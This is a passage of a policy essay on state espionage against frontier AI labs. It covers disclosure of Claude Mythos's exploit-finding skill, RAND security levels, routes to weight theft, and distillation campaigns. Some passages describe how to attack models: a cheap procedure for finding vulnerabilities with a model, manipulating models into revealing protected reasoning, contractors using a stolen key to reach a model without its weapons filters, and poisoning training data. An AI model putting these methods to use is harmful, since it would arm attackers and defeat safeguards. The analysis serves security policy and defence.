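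Silence can attract attention as well. Bostrom points out that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb. Soviet spies were already reporting on the British programme, so the letter was at most one cause of the Soviet bomb programme. Still, a lab that has published a long system card with every major model would be conspicuous if it suddenly stopped.

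### What states know already

States can also learn what a lab can do by reading its papers, testing its products and hiring its former employees, so an announcement adds little to what they can learn about a model already on sale. It adds much more about a model that customers can't use, though the lab may not be the first to reveal it. A draft of Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos, which described the model as far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities, leaked before the company was ready to announce it.

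For an announcement to make a lab a target, states also have to believe it. For years AI companies said openly that they were building AGI, and most governments treated them much like other ambitious technology companies. Governments would have reacted very differently to a company that announced a private nuclear arsenal. Officials may have dismissed the talk of AGI as marketing, or as a far-fetched ambition like colonising Mars. They may also have expected progress to be too gradual to give one company a decisive lead.

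This is fair evidence that a vague claim about the future attracts little attention. It is weaker evidence about spies, since intelligence services don't publish their targets and may have been interested while ministers were not. It is also weak evidence about what happens when a lab makes a specific claim, backed by tests, about a model that already exists, as Anthropic did in April 2026.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

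On April 7 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said AI models could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it.

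*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) supplied the technical evidence. Anthropic's previous best model turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks. Engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for a way to run their own code on someone else's machine and had a complete one by the next morning. A later post, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), named this skill at building attacks as one of the main reasons for the model's restricted release.

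Anthropic also revealed much about how to use such a model. Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code in an isolated environment, asked the model in a short prompt to find a security flaw, and let it experiment. They gave each copy of the model a different file, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain flaws, and asked a final copy to check the reports. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000. Anyone with a comparable model could follow this procedure. According to Carlini and colleagues, these skills also came from general improvements, so a rival could conclude that building a better general model would be enough to get them.

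Anthropic withheld the weights, the training methods and the details of most of the flaws, over 99% of which were still unpatched. For some of these flaws it published hashes, short codes computed from the documents that describe them. Nobody can reconstruct a document from its hash, but once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text is the same. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw.

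A hash proves that Anthropic had written something by April 7, but it can't show that the flaw is serious, and Carlini and colleagues conceded that some of their claims would be difficult to verify in the meantime. As a partial check, they reported that outside contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases.

Eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, got access at the start, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million worth of free use. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In October it replaced the arrangement with three levels of access that security professionals can apply for.

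Outsiders disagreed about whether the caution was real. Willison (2026), an independent developer, accepted that it was in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. InfoQ (2026) described a Reddit discussion in which people suspected marketing and recalled GPT-2, which OpenAI had announced but withheld over safety concerns years earlier. An intelligence service that shared their suspicion would have had little new reason to target Anthropic. But the restriction made Anthropic's claim about the model more believable, as did the 27-year-old flaw that OpenBSD's own developers had to fix.

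### What governments did next

Ten days after the announcement, Fortune (2026) reported that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, planned to meet Amodei about Mythos. The model had evidently got the administration's attention, since the meeting was planned even though relations with the company were tense at the time.

At a closed meeting in Singapore, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic officials for access to Mythos. Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, which summarises a New York Times report, says that Anthropic refused and that American officials thought Beijing had almost certainly approved the request. This is the best evidence that publicity drew a state's attention, because the representative must have already heard of Mythos to ask for it by name. But openly asking for access is very different from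 stealing the model.

In June the American government put export controls on Anthropic's newest models. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a single unnamed source who said this was partly because the government suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Fortune (2026) described another cause, a warning from Amazon's chief executive after the company's researchers got restricted information about cyberattacks out of the model. Even if the suspicion is correct, such a group might have gone after a leading lab's best model whether or not the lab had announced a dangerous capability.

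By August Chinese officials thought models like Mythos could serve as offensive weapons and questioned why Anthropic had denied China access for normal purposes, according to The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons ahead of Xi's visit*. They had no immediate plan to act against American labs, but were preparing sanctions and other measures in case Washington moved against Chinese AI companies. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that on August 30 a social media account linked to the state broadcaster demanded proof, before any serious talks on AI, that American labs face the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. In a September article, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to Chinese infrastructure. *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a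 cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) called the article a rare official statement of this kind.

All of this followed the April announcement, but much of it also had other causes. The two governments were preparing for a summit, and American officials suspected Chinese companies of training their systems on American models. Amodei had also called on Washington to curb China's AI capabilities, and China's foreign ministry responded the same week that Chen's article drew attention, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Chen also named an OpenAI model, which suggests that he was worried about American cyber models in general, and only partly about Anthropic's publicity.

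Publicity also came from outside Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reported that in June an American official said Mythos had found flaws in classified government systems within hours. A foreign agency would probably take this more seriously than a company's announcement, since the official had no product to sell.

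Criminals and spies seem not to have needed the model, since the attackers in the cyber cases that Anthropic described in 2026 used weaker ones. To find out whether the announcement led to more attempts at theft, researchers would need to count attacks on Anthropic before and after April 7 and compare them with attacks on a lab that had a similar model but did not announce it. Such a lab would be unlikely to take part.

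The announcement very probably increased Beijing's interest in Mythos. Whether it also increased the risk of theft is much less clear, because Chinese intelligence already had good reasons to target one of the world's leading AI companies. A small, unknown lab would take a bigger risk by making the same announcement, because it would alert spies to something they might otherwise have missed and would probably have weaker security.

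### Giving defenders a head start

Openness protected other people's software more obviously than it protected Anthropic. Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* reports that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, used Mythos Preview to ship 271 additional fixes in April, over 20 times its monthly average. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Each patch makes a stolen copy of the model slightly less useful, because the thief has one fewer flaw to exploit. But patches don't protect the weights from theft, and the thief could use the model to look for new flaws.

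Patches can also help attackers. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what was wrong, then target people who haven't updated. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could build attacks from known flaws of this kind, so a patch helps only those who install it quickly.

Giving more defenders access to the model also gives a state more places to try to break in. If each organisation had an independent 1% chance per year of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one breach in a year would be 39% among 50 organisations and 87% among 200. These odds are hypothetical, and Anthropic required the new partners to meet its security standards. Partners ran the model through Anthropic's or a cloud provider's servers, so an intruder would normally get only the use of the model, which Anthropic could cut off.

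### Delay, redaction and confidential reports

A lab could avoid some of the attention by announcing later. In June Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. If it was right, a lab that stayed quiet for three months would use up a quarter to half of the time defenders had to prepare. Delay may not keep the capability secret either. Bostrom suggests that secrets may leak faster as a country's technological lead grows, and that it may be impossible to hide weapons more than about one generation ahead of an enemy's. A short delay to fix the worst flaws is easy to justify, but a delay lasting until competitors catch up would leave everyone else unprepared.

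Redaction lets a lab publish its conclusions without the details an attacker could use. Anthropic's February risk report listed one appendix only as "[Appendix redacted]", so readers could see that something was missing but not its subject. The label openly marks the gap, but a spy can also learn from it that there is something worth finding. It would be better for the lab to describe what it removed and why, as SB 53 requires. Labs should usually leave test scores in, because a thief gains very little from them.

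A lab can also report a capability to a government in confidence, which gives officials time to prepare without alerting foreign states through a public announcement. In the spring of 2026 the Trump administration planned a voluntary system for reporting advanced AI releases, but Trump delayed it, saying he didn't want to threaten America's lead over China. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that a slimmer order followed a few weeks later and explicitly barred mandatory licensing.

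Confidential reporting only works if the government can keep the secret. If Mythos found flaws in classified American systems within hours, a capable attacker might find some too, and a central file of every lab's most dangerous capabilities would be a valuable target. The government might also want the capability for itself, or use what it learns to pressure the lab. Confidential reporting makes most sense for the details of an attack or a security weakness, alongside a public statement that the capability exists.

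### What secrecy costs

If Anthropic had said nothing in April, Mozilla and the other partners could still have received the model under confidentiality agreements, but the hospitals, water companies and banks outside the group would have had no reason to hurry. Legislators would have been writing rules for the weaker models they knew about. Governments could hardly have negotiated about the danger if one of them did not know it existed. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites the security concerns around Mythos as a reason for the United States and China to start talks on reducing AI risk.

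If labs stayed silent, the public would also lose its chance to object. People have an interest in knowing about a risk they live with, even if they can do little to reduce it, and a company that keeps its model's capabilities secret decides alone whether the risk is acceptable. Critics who think the labs exaggerate would have no claims to test.

Secrecy might even expose staff to more pressure. If a lab hides a capability, a state that wants to know whether it exists has to find out from a person, so any employee who knows becomes a possible target. Announcing the capability removes that reason to pursue employees who know only that it exists. A state would still have reason to pursue the few who know how the model works.

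Secrecy would also make it much harder for employees to warn anyone. The people who signed the July statement, and Coxon in September, could talk about dangers that their employers had already described in public. An employee worried about a secret model would have to reveal the secret to explain why, which would probably break a confidentiality agreement and could tell a foreign state what the lab was hiding. SB 53 protects staff who report a serious danger to the authorities, but the public may never hear what they reported.

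## What a state could steal from a lab, and how hard it is to prevent

A foreign intelligence service's obvious target at a lab is the model weights, but it could also steal the research secrets behind the models, the code that trains and runs them, and the lab's plans for what to build next.

| Asset | What the thief gains | What else the thief needs | When it loses value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A working model, without the owner's filters or monitoring | Chips to run it | As newer models overtake it, often within months |
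| Research secrets | Better results from every model the thief trains later | Chips for training, data and skilled researchers | When others find the same method or a better one, after weeks or years |
| Code | Tested software for training and running models, and a view of the safeguards | Similar hardware, and engineers to adapt the software | Gradually, as the lab rewrites it |
| Plans | Warning of what the lab will do, and of which ideas failed | People who understand the research | When the lab carries them out or drops them |

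Stealing a model's weights is a quick way for a state to get the model without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a guide for labs and policymakers, cites estimates that training GPT-4 cost $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. A thief with the weights would need only the model's architecture, which is the arrangement of layers that the weights fit into, and chips to run the model. An engineer could remember the architecture, and a thief might be able to work it out from the weights. RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), so a billion tokens, or about 750 million words, would have cost less than $5,000. A state with a few targets in mind could easily afford that, but one that wanted to use the model across its whole economy would need a great many chips.

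A stolen model loses its commercial value much faster than its capacity to do harm. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and had released three successors by the end of November, so nobody could build much of a business on a copy taken in the spring. But the copy would be no worse than before at biology, or at finding flaws in unpatched software.

A state that wants to build its own models would gain more from stealing research secrets than from stealing a finished model. RAND's follow-up report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. A thief who stole this technique before its inventors published it would have had no model to run, but could have improved every language model they trained afterwards.

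Better methods can also make up for a shortage of chips. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If that trend holds, stealing all the methods of a rival who is six months ahead would be like having about 1.7 times as many chips, or 8 times as many if the rival is two years ahead. In practice, thieves would get only some of the methods and would need time to make them work. They would also need a good supply of chips, although a thief without any could sell the methods to someone who had enough.

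The Chinese company DeepSeek shows that good methods can lower the cost of training a strong model but don't remove the need for expensive hardware. It reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model, which was competitive with leading American models on several tests. That figure left out earlier research and experiments, and outside analysts think the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware.

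Code and plans get less attention, but they can save a thief a lot of work. A rival that learns a lab spent six months on an approach and then dropped it can avoid repeating that work. Reading the code for a lab's filters also makes them easier to get past.

### Theft, sabotage and hiring

A lab may never notice a theft, because it still has everything it had before. Sabotage damages or changes what the lab has. An attacker might wreck a training run, or slip material into the training data so that the finished model misbehaves in certain situations. The best-known case of sabotage by computer is Stuxnet, a worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant around 2010. Both RAND reports concentrate on theft rather than sabotage.

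A state doesn't need chips or researchers to benefit from sabotage, so one with no hope of catching up might prefer to slow the leader down. The same break-in could serve for theft or sabotage, since an intruder who can copy a model may also be able to alter it.

Hiring is usually lawful. Researchers can take their general skills to a new employer, and California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, refuses to enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor. Trade secret law forbids them to take specific confidential information. In practice, general skills and confidential information are hard to separate, because a researcher who remembers which experiments failed is valuable to a new employer even without taking any documents.

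American politicians often treat all of this as one campaign. In June 2026 lawmakers warned that China was targeting American AI through espionage, hacking and commercial investment, according to IANS's *US warns China stealing AI secrets* (2026). A government may have good reasons to restrict Chinese investment, but buying shares is not stealing, and counting it as theft makes the problem look bigger than the evidence supports. The remedies also differ, since better network security doesn't stop a researcher from accepting a job in Beijing.

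### RAND's attackers and security levels

Most of the vocabulary for discussing theft from labs comes from a 2024 RAND report. RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them from frontier AI companies, and sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. They defined five security levels, each meant to withstand the attacker class with the same number.

| Attacker class | Typical attacker | Effort, at most | Level meant to withstand it |
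|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | Leading states' agencies, in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | The most capable agencies, in their highest-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | SL5 |

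The budget grows a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5. The classes describe operations, not countries, so a lab could face an OC4 operation from China one year and an OC5 operation the next. An announcement could hurt a lab by moving it up a state's list of priorities, because defences that were good enough against the state's routine operations may no longer be enough.

RAND identified 38 routes to a model's weights and grouped them into nine categories. Fifteen of the routes, in four categories, are ordinary computer intrusion: running unauthorised code, misusing credentials, breaking the system that controls access, and bypassing that system. Seven involve physical access, including an armed break-in or a military takeover. Five work through people, such as by bribery or extortion. Three go through suppliers, and three use unusual kinds of access to data or networks, such as wiretaps. The remaining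 five are specific to AI, including distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the outputs of the lab's model.

RAND included a route in its list if it found evidence that somebody had used it in a real attack on a digital system, or if the experts vouched for it. The experts then rated how feasible each route was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5. They imagined a single operation against an average technology company with only basic defences, and counted it as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights. The ratings therefore do not measure the chance that a particular lab will lose its model. A theft might take several successful steps, but a persistent state can also try many times.

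Eight of the routes were probably feasible only for states. The experts mostly agreed about what amateurs and criminals can do but disagreed much more about states, so SL4 and SL5, the levels that matter most here, rest on the least reliable judgments. The experts did agree that insiders are a serious risk.

Labs and their critics now use RAND's scale. Anthropic names SL4 in its recommendations for the whole industry, as Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, on thezvi. But Anthropic applies its own scale to itself, and its current standard, ASL-3, does not cover attacks by states.

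### What makes weights hard to protect, and what helps

A lab can't lock its best model in a vault, because customers want to use it at any hour and staff have to work on it. A state agency that has spent years building its tools can also reuse them, so each further attack costs far less than the first, which simple cost estimates tend to miss. RAND lists American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft among the organisations that have suffered severe breaches despite having much more experience of espionage than any AI company. It also cites a former FBI director's suggestion that China has more than 175,000 hackers.

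A lab can slow the theft of a model's weights by restricting how much data leaves the computers that hold them. This is practical because a frontier model's weights take up terabytes, while the answers customers need are tiny by comparison. At 100 megabits per second, a two-terabyte file would take about 44 hours to copy out. If the lab limited all outgoing traffic to 1 megabit per second, the copy would take about 185 days, and Anthropic would probably have released a newer model by then. The limit would also give the lab's security team more time to notice an intruder, but it would not stop someone from walking out with the weights on a storage device.

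Few people need a copy of the weights to do their jobs, since most can use the model through an interface that doesn't expose them. This is partly why RAND considered weights more practical to protect than architecture or training data.

### Why knowledge is harder to guard than a file

Limiting traffic is useless for protecting an idea. A two-page description of a training method might take up five kilobytes, which the same 1-megabit connection could transmit in a twenty-fifth of a second. Someone could also memorize the method and share it outside the lab.

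Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's scale to research secrets after consulting 20 experts, and found 44 ways a secret could get out. They explain that a single method may exist in code, design documents, chat messages and the memory of everyone who worked on it, so a lab has to secure all of those places to protect it. Some methods are also visible from outside. For example, once a company sells a model that reasons at length before it answers, its rivals know it can be done and can start looking for a way.

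Some valuable ideas are hard to protect because they are so simple. Someone could have given away the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in an overheard phone call. The experts rated stealing secrets through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. Employees may also leak secrets without being targeted, by saying too much at a conference or a party.

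The main defence is compartmentalisation, limiting each person to the information and spaces their work requires. RAND sets out five "insight security levels" that apply it more and more strictly. The lowest two are mostly ordinary good practice. The third adds formal classification of information, separate parts of the network for sensitive work, and a programme to detect insider threats. At the fourth and fifth, staff might work in isolated rooms shielded against electronic eavesdropping, undergo government-standard vetting, and accept limits on their travel and communications. A company might need a government's help to do all of this.

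Compartmentalisation slows research down, because researchers make progress partly by hearing about one another's results. It may also drive away people who came to AI from universities and expect to publish. And it conflicts with some of the labs' other promises. Amodei, for example, has offered to embed outside evaluators, which increases the number of people who might learn a secret.

A lab could reasonably choose strong protection for its weights and weaker protection for its know-how, and RAND allows for this. But someone who steals the weights can learn some of the methods from them. A determined lab has a fair chance of keeping the weights, which are a very large file, from most attackers. It can probably only delay the theft of an idea that fits into two sentences and that hundreds of employees use every day.

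### The cases on record

The clearest case of AI espionage involves Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google. Macias (2026), in *Google engineer stole AI secrets for China, Senate hears in explosive testimony*, reported a former CIA officer's account that Ding used the stolen technology to build a company. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

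According to prosecutors, Ding began uploading confidential files to a personal account in May 2022, while working for Google. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a single supercomputer. He was in contact with one Chinese technology company about a senior job and later founded another. Google discovered the uploads in late December 2023, about 19 months after they began.

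Ding took hardware and software designs but no model weights. In convicting him of economic espionage, the jury found that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese state. The law doesn't require that the state asked him to do it. An ordinary employee with no special tools copied some of Google's most valuable secrets for about a year, which supports the experts' worry about insiders.

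The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into an internal forum where OpenAI employees discussed their research. The hacker took details of the company's technology in early 2023 but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told employees and the board that April, but not the public or the FBI, because they thought the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. That may well be right, though outsiders have only the company's word for it. The breach shows how research secrets become easier to steal when staff write down in one place what they would otherwise carry in their heads.

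Unauthorised users also got access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic described an incident in its August risk report, which The Next Web summarised. A few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software use a model. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work. This access lasted several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic learned of it from an outsider's tip and cut it off within 90 minutes. Nobody took model weights or customer data, or got into the company's core networks.

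Bloomberg had reported what was probably the same incident on April 21, though neither account makes the connection. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) recounts Bloomberg's report that people who shared information about unreleased models on the chat service Discord gained access to Mythos Preview the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for a contractor. According to Fortune (2026), they guessed where to find the model using information that other hackers had stolen from Mercor, a start-up that supplies AI training. The Discord users gave Bloomberg a live demonstration and said they had acted out of curiosity.

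Access alone can do damage, even if the owner later cuts it off. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) on thezvi, thought it unlikely that anyone had used the model for biological weapons work and worried more about distillation. The incident also bears on whether announcements attract thieves. If Bloomberg's account is right, people who were already looking for unreleased models got into this one within hours of hearing about it, and a spy agency could have done the same with less publicity.

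On July 21, 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept up with the threat. Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said that if you work for China's Ministry of State Security today, "you're looking at frontier model companies". H. R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, said the focus on terrorism after September 11 had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese spies and researchers inside American firms. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) mentions accusations of distillation against Chinese companies and official assessments that China stole data on military aircraft, but no theft of a model's weights.

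The witnesses testified about what China wants and how well prepared America is. They know how intelligence services work, and it would be strange if Chinese spies ignored the most valuable companies in the field. But the testimony is much weaker evidence of what China has already taken.

### What the silence shows

No state is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a frontier model. The known leaks had other sources. Meta gave its LLaMA model to selected researchers in early 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a model that came close to GPT-4. RAND counts at least one of these models, and arguably both, among the most capable of its time.

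The public found out about both leaks because somebody posted the weights online for download. A spy agency would keep its copy secret. RAND reports that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years, and many of its national security interviewees said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they know of never become public. The victim may also prefer to say nothing, as OpenAI did about the breach of its forum.

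How much the silence should reassure anyone depends on how likely a theft would have been to become public. Someone might start out thinking there is a 20% chance that a state has stolen a frontier model. If a theft would have had a 25% chance of becoming public by now, hearing nothing should lower that estimate to about 16%. If the chance was 75%, the estimate should fall to about 6%. RAND's interviews suggest that 25% is closer to the truth, so the silence is only slightly reassuring.

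The behaviour of Chinese organisations is somewhat better evidence that the weights have not been stolen. A think tank representative asked Anthropic for access to Mythos in the spring, and American companies accuse Chinese firms of going to great lengths to copy their models through distillation. People who already had the weights would have little reason to ask for access or distil the models. But an intelligence service that had stolen a model might well not tell a think tank or a private company.

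Disclosure laws leave large gaps too. California's SB 53 requires a lab to report stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death or injury. Now that Anthropic is a public company, it has to tell investors about a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that the attack is material, unless the U.S. attorney general finds that disclosure would endanger national security or public safety. The theft of a leading model's weights would surely be material. If Anthropic reports no theft in the future, that should be slightly better evidence than before that none happened, though the company could have failed to detect one.

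### How much would a theft matter?

Some of the fear may be exaggerated, because anyone can already download very good models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, found that American businesses widely use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, nearly as good as the best models and easy to customise. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the owner of the coding tool Cursor, among the companies in the investigation. If Chinese models are about six months behind, stealing an American one saves about six months, minus the time it takes to get the stolen model running.

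A shortage of chips would also limit what a country could do with what it stole. It couldn't run a stolen model for hundreds of millions of people or make full use of a stolen training method. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told the July hearing that chip production gives America a "large structural advantage" and that Washington should crack down harder on smuggling. If he is right, controlling the chips may protect America's lead better than guarding the labs' files.

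But a shortage of chips is also a reason to steal. Weights are most valuable to a country that struggles to train models itself, and a spying operation needs far fewer chips to run a model than the lab needed to train it. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, told the House's China committee in April that China's weaknesses in capital, talent and semiconductors increasingly push it towards illegitimate means. The Trump administration has also been inconsistent about selling China the chips a thief would want. In April 2025 it blocked sales of Nvidia's H20, which is well suited to running models at scale, and reversed the decision in July.

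The point about short-lived advantages applies best to a thief who gets in once. An intruder who stays in the network can copy each new model as the lab finishes it. A few months can also matter a great deal in cyberattacks. A state that had obtained Mythos Preview in April could have looked for unpatched flaws before Anthropic's partners fixed them, and a model six months behind would have been a poor substitute. The House committees concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If they are right, the strength of China's open models doesn't show that taking things from American labs makes little difference.

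Open models are also no substitute for the ones that labs keep private. Mowshowitz wrote that it would be "extremely bad" if someone stole Anthropic's Model 2. A model that could do most of a lab's research would help the thief build its successor, so the advantage might grow after the theft instead of fading. Today's models go out of date quickly, but that becomes less reassuring as labs get closer to recursive self-improvement.

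The sceptics have the better case on ordinary commercial competition. A company would find it hard to sell a stolen model openly, and would have to replace it within months. If the company only wants a better product, it can train its own model on an American model's answers without breaking into anything.

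## Copying a model through its answers

A company may be able to copy a rival model's abilities just by asking it questions. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer writes hundreds of thousands of questions in areas where the student is weak, sends them to the teacher, and throws out the bad answers. It then trains the student to give the remaining answers to the same questions. With enough examples, the student also improves on questions that weren't in its training data.

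Labs routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones for customers, as Anthropic acknowledged in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The dispute is about distilling somebody else's model without permission, which OpenAI calls "adversarial distillation" in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*.

Any customer can try to copy a lab's model by training a student model on its answers, without taking any file from the lab. The customer needs a decent model to start with and the chips to train it. The copy is imperfect because the student gets only what it picks up from the answers. A thief who takes the weights has the exact model, including abilities that nobody has thought to ask about.

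### What the student learns

Skills that show up clearly in an answer, such as writing code, using software tools or following a format, transfer well. Broad knowledge transfers less well, because even a few million answers cover only a small part of what the teacher learned from trillions of words.

The most valuable thing to copy is reasoning text, the working that a model writes out before it answers, because it shows the student model each step towards the answer. *The Distillation Game* (2026) measured the difference this makes with a small student, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, and teachers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On a set of school arithmetic problems, the student scored 3% after training on questions and final answers alone, and 52–55% after training on the teachers' working. On harder competition problems, the working helped much less, raising the score from 11% to 12–16%.

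The arithmetic result probably overstates how much the student learned. Before this training it scored below 1%, but Meta reports about 78% for its tuned version of the same small model. The teachers' worked solutions may mostly have drawn out a skill the student already had. That would still help someone copying a model, but it wouldn't turn a weak model into a frontier one.

Labs now hide much of this reasoning or show customers only a summary, and copiers try to recover it. Anthropic says DeepSeek gave Claude finished answers and asked it to imagine and write out the reasoning behind them step by step. OpenAI says that from early July 2026 a group manipulated its models into reproducing their protected reasoning, without breaking its encryption or getting into a database. Downing (2026) reports in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* that the group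 made 16,000 extraction requests across 4,000 accounts. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI blamed people associated with Moonshot for part of the campaign but offered no hard evidence.

One model can also help train another by scoring its work. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever behavior scores well. Anthropic found DeepSeek using Claude to do the scoring.

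Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is true of refusals, which a copier has no reason to collect. But the safeguards also limit what can be copied, since a copier can't train on weapons advice that the original model refuses to give. The campaigns Anthropic described mostly targeted reasoning, coding and tool use. Coding is the worrying one, because a model that codes well is also more useful for cyberattacks.

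### Six companies and three agencies

OpenAI and Microsoft began investigating after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. In February 2026, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American labs, according to TechInformed. Lawfare noted that Google had reported an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model. Anthropic published the most detailed report the same month. It attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

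Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fake accounts at once and mixed the companies' questions with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

In an April memo to federal agencies, the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused "mostly China-based actors" of industrial-scale copying, as reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made the broadest accusation on September 8. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), named six companies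 that it said had together extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

| Company | Exchanges with Claude that Anthropic counted by February | What the advisory alleges |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Copied Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models to train R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Used GPT-4o data for Kimi K2 and Claude Fable 5 data for Kimi K3 |
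| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Copied reasoning and coding skills for its M2 model in late 2025 |
| Alibaba | No figure | Copied Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve its Qwen models |
| StepFun | No figure | Copied Claude and GPT models for Step 4 up to early 2026 |
| Z.AI (Zhipu) | No figure | Took billions of tokens of GPT-5.5 data, and copied Claude Opus, by mid-2026 |

According to the agencies, the companies spread their requests over several providers, switched automatically when one blocked them, and saved money by sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers. The agencies concluded that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of how these companies build AI.

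Parts of the advisory are careless. It lists a dozen American models that DeepSeek supposedly copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. Two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, after that period and well after the first versions of V3 and R1, though the agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI lets anyone download. These slips don't refute the main accusation, which fits what three American labs had reported separately. But they give outsiders some reason to be cautious about the details, most of which outsiders can't check.

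DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning asked Washington to stop making "unfounded accusations", though she said she had not read the specific reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026).

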